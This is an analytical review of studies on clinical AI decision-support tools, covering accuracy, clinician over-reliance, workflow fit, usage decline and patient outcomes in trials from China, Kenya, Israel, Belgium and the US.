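Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, used real patients' records and compared decisions with known outcomes. Their system, AICare, shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements influenced it, and a language model writes a summary. Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees at Chinese hospitals each assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. Participants in kidney departments estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, while those in obstetrics estimated the risk of premature birth. Some participants used AICare for their first five cases and others for their last five.

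| Measure | People | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 16 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 |
| Correct assessments, all | 8 | 25 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Correct assessments, senior staff | 5 | 14 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Correct assessments, junior staff | 3 | 11 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Only the changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant. The researchers could compare accuracy for just eight people at one hospital, so the four extra correct answers and the two extra mistakes by junior staff could easily be chance. Still, higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is a concern, because confident clinicians may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

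Screen recordings of 12 participants showed that senior staff inspected individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior staff. Zhu and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians were testing the AI's reasoning while junior ones used it to organise their own. They worry that junior staff could come to accept the AI's conclusions without checking them. Checking was sometimes necessary, as when one senior doctor found that the summary warned about digestive disease in a patient whose record listed none.

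### The dispute over measuring reliance

Many experiments judge a system by whether clinicians follow its advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman and colleagues argue that this misses much of what makes a system useful. These experiments treat AI as a second opinion that a clinician accepts or rejects, so they don't capture its other uses. A hospital might use AI to find information, coordinate a team or, as in the heart pump study, prepare a meeting. Clinicians may also use an AI's explanation to talk to a patient or justify a decision to a colleague.

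They recommend measuring the work clinicians are trying to do. For example, radiologists in an experiment could write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's answer. They still want researchers to keep some measures of trust and reliance, and there are good reasons to do so.

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, so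 these figures measure how strongly radiologists responded to an error, not how many patients a real product would harm.

The same tool can both help and mislead the same doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with computer-simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. An assistant that used language models listened to each consultation, and the researchers randomly decided whether the doctor could see its suggestions. Doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 74.6 percent of consultations with visible suggestions, compared with 62.3 percent without them.

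When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8 percent of the time. Doctors who could not see it made the same mistake 38.8 percent of the time. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8 percent figure, but it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The comparison probably favors the assistant, since doctors could not consult any reference sources of their own. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

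Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that offered some doctors flawed AI advice and others error-free advice. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult it. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the flawed advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points from the control group's 84.9 percent.

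Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Without testing the model alone, a researcher might have concluded that it had little to offer.

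The right measure depends on the task. When a mammogram has a known correct rating, researchers can learn a lot from how radiologists respond to right and wrong suggestions. But when experts disagree about how much fluid a patient needs, agreement with the AI is a poor measure of the quality of care. Even then, some advice is clearly dangerous, and researchers still need to know whether clinicians would notice.

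Safeguards against over-reliance on AI can add to clinicians' time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. Bach and colleagues tried a different approach with six Danish eye doctors, whose hospital uses AI to mark signs of diabetic retinopathy on retinal images. The marks can draw attention away from glaucoma or a tumour, which the AI does not look for. The researchers' prototype added steps for doctors to hear the patient's story first, justify their decision and consider the opposite. The doctors recognised the danger but worried about the extra time, because they have to finish each screening within an hour while the patient waits at the hospital.

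### What test cases leave out

The clinicians in the sepsis experiment saw cases on a screen, so they had no patient to examine. Eleven of the 24 said that they would next gather more information at the bedside, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid was likely to help. One said they would settle a disagreement with the AI about fluids this way. A few minutes of examination might therefore have reversed some of the acceptances and rejections that the researchers recorded.

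Clinicians also usually work through test cases without interruptions. Zhu and colleagues held their sessions in a quiet office, and Cusacovich and colleagues told doctors to use a headset at home, somewhere they would not be disturbed. An emergency doctor who is interrupted 20 times an hour has three minutes between interruptions on average. At that rate, about two in three of the AICare cases, which took just under two minutes each, would have included an interruption.

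Consultations in the Spanish experiment took 10.7 percent longer with the assistant, which matters little to a doctor at home with no patients waiting. In Pinggu, where a clinician may see 75 patients a day for about three minutes each, the same percentage would add about 24 minutes to the day.

It is hard to predict how this pressure would change the results. A doctor with a full waiting room might ignore the tool, which would reduce both its benefits and its harms. Or the doctor might accept its advice without checking, which would make over-reliance worse than in the experiments. The same doctor could do both on one shift, so researchers need records from live care to see whether use falls during a shift and which advice doctors still follow.

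## Trials and usage records from live care

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI decision support on its patients twice in 2025. Most of these patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who treats everything from coughs to high blood pressure. In both tests, clinicians who had the AI wrote better treatment plans, but neither test found a clear improvement in patients' health.

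### A check that runs in the background

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how Penda arrived at the tool, AI Consult. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees for some common conditions to its record software. Together with other quality work, the decision trees raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year, but the trees covered few of the situations clinicians faced.

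Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, which used a language model, in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button and choose what they wanted feedback on. They used it in about 60 percent of visits and often did not act on correct feedback.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves to another, the model checks the record so far and returns green, yellow or red. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, although they can still keep their original decision.

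Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed nothing when there was no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, until the green tick was added. To satisfy early red alerts, clinicians would also have had to record more of the patient's history than they normally did. The extra detail was reasonable to request, but recording all of it would have changed the visit too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

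Penda's staff discovered only when they shadowed clinicians at work that responses had become too slow to be useful when many people used the system at once. Engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Speed was also a reason for choosing GPT-4o over models that reason for longer before answering.

Penda changed how clinicians worked as well as the tool. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so any advice about those medicines came too late to use. Penda coached them to write during the visit.

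### What changed after the first month

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of those visits, chosen at random, without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. It could also calculate this rate for clinicians without AI Consult, because the model checked their records without showing them the results. At first the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so clinicians with AI Consult were apparently ignoring or missing many of the alerts. In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues explained the tool and coached others, and managers sent clinicians their own rates along with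 a comparison to their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent among the rest.

The table shows how much less often clinicians with AI Consult made errors than those without it.

| Type of error | February | March and April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
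| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

The February differences in diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. Coaching is a plausible reason for the later improvement, but during February Penda was also making the software faster and adjusting its alerts, and clinicians were getting used to the software. Penda did not coach a random selection of clinicians, so the study can't show how much each of these contributed.

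These percentages are relative reductions, and many errors remained with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Combined with the 13 percent reduction, this implies that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without AI Consult and 49 percent with it. Reviewers who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

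Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. The reviewers saw only the record, so a clinician who told a mother when to bring her child back but did not write it down could lose marks. Better notes are less likely to explain why clinicians with AI Consult prescribed the wrong medicines less often.

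Ranking clinicians by unresolved red alerts also gave them an incentive to clear those alerts. For diagnosis this was a fairly good target, since reviewers found errors in 46 percent of visits left in red and 21 percent of those left in green. For tests, reviewers found errors about equally often whatever the final colour, so clinicians could improve their ranking by clearing red alerts without necessarily choosing better tests.

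The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The difference is about the length of a whole visit in the rural clinics near Beijing. Some clinicians complained of too many alerts or of advice that kept changing. One received a red alert for prescribing an injection, even though they had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

About a week after the visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they felt. In the AI group, 3.8 percent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40 percent of patients gave an answer. The same calls also suggest that patients' behaviour is a poor guide to the quality of care. Of the patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9 percent went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3 percent of those who had received only appropriate ones.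 Korom and colleagues think patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A tool that prevents unnecessary antibiotics could therefore look like a failure if it were judged by how many patients go elsewhere.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded this study, helped to analyse it and selected the reviewers.

### The randomised trial

A more independent test started four days after the first one ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because what an officer learned from the AI with one patient could affect how they treated the next. OpenAI gave Penda computing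 credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing each patient's group. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted as treatment failure.

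Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). But after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI. The uncertainty range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The invented figures below show how this imbalance can reverse a comparison.

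| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In each of these clinics, the AI reduces failures by a quarter. It looks harmful overall only because most of its patients attend the clinic where failure is more common. In the actual trial, the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate was very imprecise.

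The panel also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits and rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group. The odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71 percent higher. As in the first study, the panel could judge only what the clinician had written.

The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although a statistical test suggested that visits were slightly longer with AI. The AI cost about four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics.

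### Why better plans may not show up in patients' health

Most people who visit a primary care clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the clinician does. The first study found about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. If one in 35 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks, preventing them would lower the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.8 percent. A trial needs very many patients to detect such a small change.

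The approximate number of patients needed in each group is

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the failure rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The figure of 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. Agweyu and colleagues also multiplied by 1.5, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and allowed for losing touch with 10 percent of patients. With the same allowances, the formula gives these totals for both groups together.

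| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | About 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | About 36,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.8% | About 244,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.4% | 0.3% | About 182,000 |

The researchers planned for the scenario in the first row and set a target of 9,000 patients. With that many, they could expect to detect AI Consult's effect only if it halved treatment failure, which would be a large effect for advice that clinicians are free to ignore. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, similar to the second row. They considered extending the trial to study deaths and hospital admissions, but simulations showed that they would need more than 100,000 patients.

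Other steps between a better decision and a healthier patient can also fail. Of 1,000 red alerts that a panel reviewed, clinicians fully followed only 195, partly followed 573 and rejected 232. The panel considered 92 percent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

A correct diagnosis does not help a patient who gets no treatment. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, only 23 of 132 in the AI group and 36 of 153 in the control group started treatment. Of the adults they assessed, clinicians classified about half as at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5 to 6 percent of that half. In both cases, the largest drop-off in patients came after the step that the AI was best placed to improve. The trial also followed patients for only two weeks, and any benefit of treating high blood pressure would take years to appear.

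The control group may also have benefited from the AI, because some of its clinicians had probably just spent up to eleven weeks using AI Consult in the first study. Korom and colleagues found that users gradually learned to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If those clinicians kept the habit, the trial compared clinicians who had the AI with a group that included some who had already learned from it.

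### An emergency department where use fell

AI Consult checks every visit automatically, so the number of times it runs does not show whether clinicians want it. Records from SHAKED, a system built on several language models at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, are more informative because researchers tracked how often doctors chose to open it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises their four-week study, published in *Nature Medicine*, of 1,138 patients in two emergency units, one with SHAKED and one without.

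According to Yesil, expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no harm to patients. But use fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Doctors also opened SHAKED less often as a shift went on, with each extra hour at work lowering the odds by 28 percent. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half of all patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 21 percent after four hours and about 7 percent after eight.

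Yesil attributes this to fatigue and to doctors' need to protect their speed. That is plausible, but the figures could look much the same if doctors opened SHAKED mainly for new patients and saw fewer of them later in a shift, or if the department was busiest at those hours. The week-to-week decline may have another cause, such as fading curiosity. Doctors also used SHAKED selectively, and the odds of their opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

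Some doctors may also have stopped opening SHAKED because its advice, however appropriate, told them nothing new.

### The hospital's own figures

In July 2026, SHAKED's developer, the neurologist Shahar Shelly, gave the Israeli news site Ynet a much more favourable account, saying that the system had shortened the time to hospital admission by an hour and specialist consultations by 25 minutes. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), the system had by then been in use for six months, in both the adult and children's emergency departments.

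The two accounts cover different periods and partly different patients. Their measures also differ slightly, since time to admission applies only to patients who need a hospital bed, while the study's length of stay includes people who went home. Still, the accounts are hard to reconcile. The study found that consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with SHAKED (P = 0.077), which implies a plausible range from about 20 minutes faster to one minute slower. That range excludes an average saving of 25 minutes. The news reports also don't include the hospital's basis for comparison. If the hospital compared its figures with those from an earlier month, a change in staffing or patient numbers could account for part of the difference.

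The usage rate makes the claimed one-hour saving harder to explain. If doctors open SHAKED for 30 percent of the patients they admit, it would have to save 200 minutes for each of those patients to lower the average by an hour. The saving is easier to believe if it comes from functions that work without a doctor opening it. Technion UK describes two such functions: alerts about patients who may soon get worse and a ranking of who most urgently needs a scan. Patients can wait hours for a scan, so a better order could make a real difference to some of them.

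The hospital's examples show another possible benefit that an average would hide. In one, doctors suspected that a young woman was having a stroke. SHAKED flagged that she had had complex dental work two weeks earlier, and a specialist found an infected gum. In another, it linked a baby's broken thigh to an injury from a visit the month before, which raised the suspicion of abuse. The head of the children's department said that staff would have discussed the case and consulted a specialist anyway. In both cases, SHAKED found an earlier entry in the record, and a hospital might need many months to collect enough such cases to measure the benefit.

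SHAKED was still in use in October 2026, when Shelly warned at a conference that years of help with decisions could weaken doctors' ability to make them. In an article published in partnership with the hospital, Ynet reports that Shelly's remedy is to leave gaps in the reasoning for the doctor to fill. This might protect doctors' skills, but it would also make the tool more work to use, and doctors already open it less and less as a shift goes on.

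### Where AI did speed up the department

Taylor and colleagues evaluated AI support for triage, the sorting of newly arrived patients by urgency, and found that patients did move through the emergency department more quickly. A nurse has to triage every patient, so the advice supports a decision the nurse is about to make anyway.

Triage also determines the order of the queue. A doctor who reaches the right diagnosis ten minutes sooner may save the patient no time if the scanner is busy or the ward has no free bed. Moving a very sick patient to the front starts that patient's care sooner, and sending someone with a minor problem to a faster line frees a place for another patient. If a hospital wants shorter stays, AI is probably more useful for triage than for diagnosis.

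### What doctors ask for when they can ask anything

At the Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels, doctors can use a language model for almost any task. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a chat assistant that opens inside the patient's record. It can search the patient's documents, the hospital's procedures and medical literature. It runs on the hospital's own server and appears only when someone asks for it.

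The hospital first held workshops to find out what doctors wanted. They most often asked for easier access to information, partly because emergency doctors there spend an average of 20 minutes per patient reading documents before a consultation. In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, 64 percent used the assistant daily. Summaries, searches and drafts of notes made up more than 70 percent of their requests. The hospital then offered it to all staff. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, again mostly to find information and draft documents rather than to work out a diagnosis.

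These totals come to only 14.5 conversations per user, or about three a month, whereas the doctors in the pilot averaged 17 in a single month. Some people will have started late, which lowers the average, and doctors who join a pilot are usually keener than their colleagues. More than half of clinicians used the assistant at least weekly, but most of the others must have used it only occasionally.

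Griot and colleagues deliberately did not measure time saved or patients' health, so nobody knows whether the summaries were good enough to rely on. The assistant reads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents about a patient, and fewer if they are long. If a patient has many records, a summary could omit an old operation or allergic reaction, and the doctor would have no reason to notice. Users also sent less feedback once the assistant became routine, so the hospital can't count on them to report such mistakes.

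### Use as a measure of fit

Opening a tool takes time, so when use is voluntary, repeated use is reasonable evidence that a doctor expects it to be worthwhile. This makes the Brussels figures more convincing than a survey. Doctors there had a system that could discuss diagnoses, but they mostly asked it to find and write things. The doctors in Pinggu also preferred their search engine to the list of diagnoses, although their clinics had little else in common with a Belgian university hospital.

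But whether doctors open a tool depends on the effort involved as well as their need for help. A doctor may need a second opinion more in the eighth hour of a shift than in the first, and still not open SHAKED because six people are waiting. Low use in those hours would then reflect poor workflow fit rather than a lack of need. To find out which explanation is right, a hospital could put the same advice where doctors can see it without opening anything. Penda did something similar when it replaced a button with a background check.

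Doctors can also use a tool often because it helps with work they shouldn't have to do. Griot and colleagues explain that doctors now often record a diagnosis twice, once in their notes and once in a structured field. An assistant that drafts notes may be popular partly because the record system requires so much writing. The assistant fits that task well, but patients might benefit more if the hospital dropped the task.

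Frequency of use also doesn't show how much each use helped. A doctor might open a tool every day to save half a minute, and once a year to catch a dangerous infection. Usage records would count the infection case as one conversation among hundreds. The records are most informative when researchers link each use to what the clinician did next, as the Kenyan trial did by checking how far clinicians followed the red alerts.

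### What trials and interviews each miss

All 36 clinicians who answered Penda's survey about AI Consult said it improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. They may well be right that it improved their decisions, but a clinician who changes a prescription after an alert rarely learns whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Unlike interviews, the trial could compare patients whose clinicians had AI Consult with similar patients whose clinicians had no AI, and it found that a large reduction in treatment failure was unlikely.

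The trial could not show why clinicians rejected so much good advice. The panel considered their response to the red alerts unjustified in 716 of 1,000 cases. Comments in Penda's survey suggest that, in at least some cases, clinicians had reasons other than stubbornness or haste. One clinician got a red alert for incomplete treatment after giving a single immediate dose, which was the full treatment. Others asked for advice that took account of the drugs available locally. The panel had only the record to judge from, and a clinician who ignored a recommended drug because the pharmacy had run out may not have written that down.

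## Whether to change the tool or the work, and for whose benefit

When a decision support system does not fit a hospital, the hospital can change the software or how its staff work. Penda did both with AI Consult, so it is unclear from its results which change mattered more. Other projects mainly changed one or the other, though few tested a change by itself.

### Three colours instead of a percentage

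In 2018, a hospital in the Austrian state of Styria began using a model that predicts delirium, a sudden confusion common among older patients. Drugs often do little for delirium once it starts. Nurses can sometimes prevent it, for example by getting patients out of bed early and making sure they have their glasses and hearing aids, so they need to know which patients to focus on.

In *Technology Acceptance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Delirium*, Jauk, Kramer and colleagues (2021) report that the software at first showed each patient's risk as a percentage. A group of senior doctors and ward nurses told the developers they did not know how to interpret it. After a month, the developers replaced the percentage with a bar divided into three risk categories and an arrow marking the patient's position. The hospital's record software also showed a yellow icon for high risk and a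 red one for very high risk. One member of the group liked the arrow because it identified patients close to the next category, which a colour alone would not show.

Seven months after the launch, 47 doctors and nurses filled in a questionnaire. Forty-two said that the tool had not added to their workload, but only 13 used it regularly and only nine considered its output in their decisions. Eighteen had not managed to fit it into their routine. Some respondents may not have counted a glance at a coloured icon as use. The questionnaire came after the redesign and the study did not measure patients' health, so the main evidence for the three categories is that the expert group preferred them. The group also overestimated the model's accuracy. One member put it at "almost 100 %", although the model had caught 74 percent of delirium cases in its pilot.

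The developers of an AI tool that predicts delirium risk put the top 5 percent of predicted risks in a red category and the next 10 percent in a yellow one, based on how common delirium was and what resources existed for preventing it (Franceschini, Valentini and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Based Delirium Risk Prediction Compared With the Validated 4AT-Score Screening Tool*). But when Franceschini and colleagues studied the tool on a trauma ward, it flagged 638 of 2,002 patients, or 32 percent, probably because half of the ward's patients were 65 or older. About a quarter of the flagged patients had delirium. A ward with enough staff to help 15 percent of its patients would have to find about twice the staff or raise the cut-offs.

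Hospitals can make such adjustments themselves. *External Validation of a Machine Learning Based Delirium Prediction Software* (2022) describes retraining the delirium model on another hospital's data before using it there. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation works with care teams at each Duke hospital to adjust its alerts for deteriorating patients, and mutes repeat alerts for six hours. Muting needs testing too, since Tuttle and colleagues found that it could silence useful sepsis alerts.

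### Designing with the people who will use it

In co-design, clinicians help decide what a system should do as well as how its screen should look. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for hospitals that build their own AI. It would have clinicians help design, buy, introduce, monitor and evaluate the AI, alongside managers, developers, safety specialists and employee representatives. In some countries the employee representatives have a legal role; German law, for example, gives them a say when an employer adopts a system that monitors staff behaviour or performance.

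It also matters which clinicians take part. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, an interview by Hagland (2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, says that a hospital redesigning its emergency department needs both nurses who specialise in informatics and triage nurses. An informatics nurse can explain how an alert moves through the record software, and a triage nurse knows what happens when it arrives halfway through a patient's assessment.

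There is little direct evidence that co-design improves patients' health. Schönfelder and colleagues developed their framework through workshops and consultation and have not tested it against another approach. HospiMedica reports that refining a delirium model with clinicians and staff at Mount Sinai in New York helped make it practical. That is plausible, but nobody introduced the same model without their help for comparison.

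Randomised trials of different systems don't settle the question either. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 trials, of which 40 had positive results. Results were mixed among the 15 trials of prediction and decision support, and the reviewers conclude that success depended on how well a system fitted the workflow. But no two of the 54 trials tested the same system in the same clinical setting, so a tool that fitted well may also have had a better model or an easier task.

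### Calling the team automatically

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, changed who responds to a warning. Its hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient's risk of serious decline from 0 to 100. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee first checked how often alerts fired and for whom, and made adjustments because the tool was too sensitive. The committee then decided to send the most urgent alerts, for scores of 60 or more, to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending physician. Team members get a text with the main reason for the alert. Duke's Sepsis Watch also relied on rapid response nurses, but the Duke nurses had to phone a doctor and make the case for treatment.

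Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals, led by the intensive care physician Thomas Nahass. After the change, staff activated the team in 37.5 percent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 percent, and deaths among these patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent. The raw figures imply 24 percent lower odds of death, but only 18 percent lower after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients.

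The study compared periods before and after the change, but hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the record, and the group was completing its move to Epic's software during the rollout. Even the adjusted result amounts to roughly one fewer death for every four additional team activations, which would be a remarkably large effect for the extra visits alone. Some teams may also have seen patients sooner than they otherwise would have. One of the researchers attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm", and together they credit the combination of training, awareness, alerts and automatic notifications.

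Another hospital used the same index differently, with nurses and doctors following a shared procedure whenever a patient's score crossed a threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) analysed 9,938 patients using a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so this is usually more convincing than comparing one year with another, though the result applies mainly to patients near the threshold. The procedure was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point drop in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

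This study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while in New Jersey more calls were part of the treatment. Both approaches make sense, because a nurse and doctor who deal with a problem early may not need the team, but if nobody notices it early, a call may save the patient's life. A hospital would therefore have to decide what the calls are for before judging its system by their number.

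Older evidence is consistent with the New Jersey study. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a British hospital that began sending abnormal vital signs automatically to its response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Both studies were before-and-after comparisons.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of an early warning system that analyses nurses' documentation. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 percent with the system and 0.95 percent without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Part of the system's success may have come from fitting nurses' work, since it used notes they were already writing. The trial can't confirm this because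 it compared the whole system with usual care.

### Pneumonia advice that ends in an order

Intermountain Healthcare in Utah built its pneumonia tool, ePNa, into the steps emergency doctors already take. The tool collects data from the patient's record and advises on diagnosis, tests, antibiotics and whether the patient should go home, to a ward or to intensive care. Much of its advice applies existing guidelines. Nathan Dean, who led the study of the tool, told The Hospitalist that the designers wanted it to need minimal input from clinicians.

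In *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022) introduced ePNa in stages at 16 community hospitals. A stepped design makes it easier to separate a tool's effect from a general trend, because hospitals that have started using the tool can be compared with those still waiting. But this trial was not randomised, so it gives less protection against other differences between the groups.

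A 2026 review, *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, gives results for ePNa in 6,848 patients. The adjusted odds of death within 30 days were 38 percent lower after ePNa was introduced (odds ratio 0.62, 95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79). The share of antibiotic choices that followed guidelines rose from 83.5 to 90.2 percent, and patients received the first dose eight minutes sooner on average. Emergency departments sent home 46.9 percent of patients, up from 29.2 percent, without a corresponding rise in later admissions.

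Those improvements in antibiotic use look small beside the large fall in deaths. Advice on tests and where to treat patients may have contributed, but changes the researchers did not measure may have too. AJMC notes that the study left out patients whose pneumonia diagnosis changed during their hospital stay, and that the researchers could not separately analyse patients whose doctors had used ePNa. Doctors used it in 67 percent of eligible visits.

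Although ePNa was built closely into clinicians' work, it did not suit every hospital. Relias Media reports that doctors in a more urban region used it for about 80 percent of suitable patients. In smaller hospitals, one family doctor often sees the patient in the emergency department and then continues treatment on the ward. ePNa fitted that arrangement less well because it ends with a set of orders for an emergency physician.

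A randomised trial tested a narrower kind of pneumonia advice, given in prompts that appear when the doctor orders antibiotics. ACP JournalWise reports that hospitals with the prompts used fewer extended-spectrum antibiotics, which act against a wider range of bacteria, than hospitals that received only educational materials. Length of stay and intensive care admissions did not differ. The hospitals with prompts also received monthly coaching and feedback reports, so this trial, too, tested several measures together.

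### Reminding oncologists to talk

Most people with cancer die without a documented serious illness conversation, which covers what a patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them. This is partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to 12 months. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt by University of Pennsylvania researchers to use mortality predictions to prompt more of these conversations in nine cancer clinics.

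*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, after 40 weeks, of a trial that randomised the order in which groups of clinics started using prompts for these conversations. Every week, clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. It linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had at least a 10 percent predicted risk of dying within 180 days. On the morning of each visit, clinicians who had not opted out received a text message suggesting a conversation.

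| Outcome | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, per visit by a high-risk patient | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversations, per visit by any other patient | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Cancer drug treatment in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
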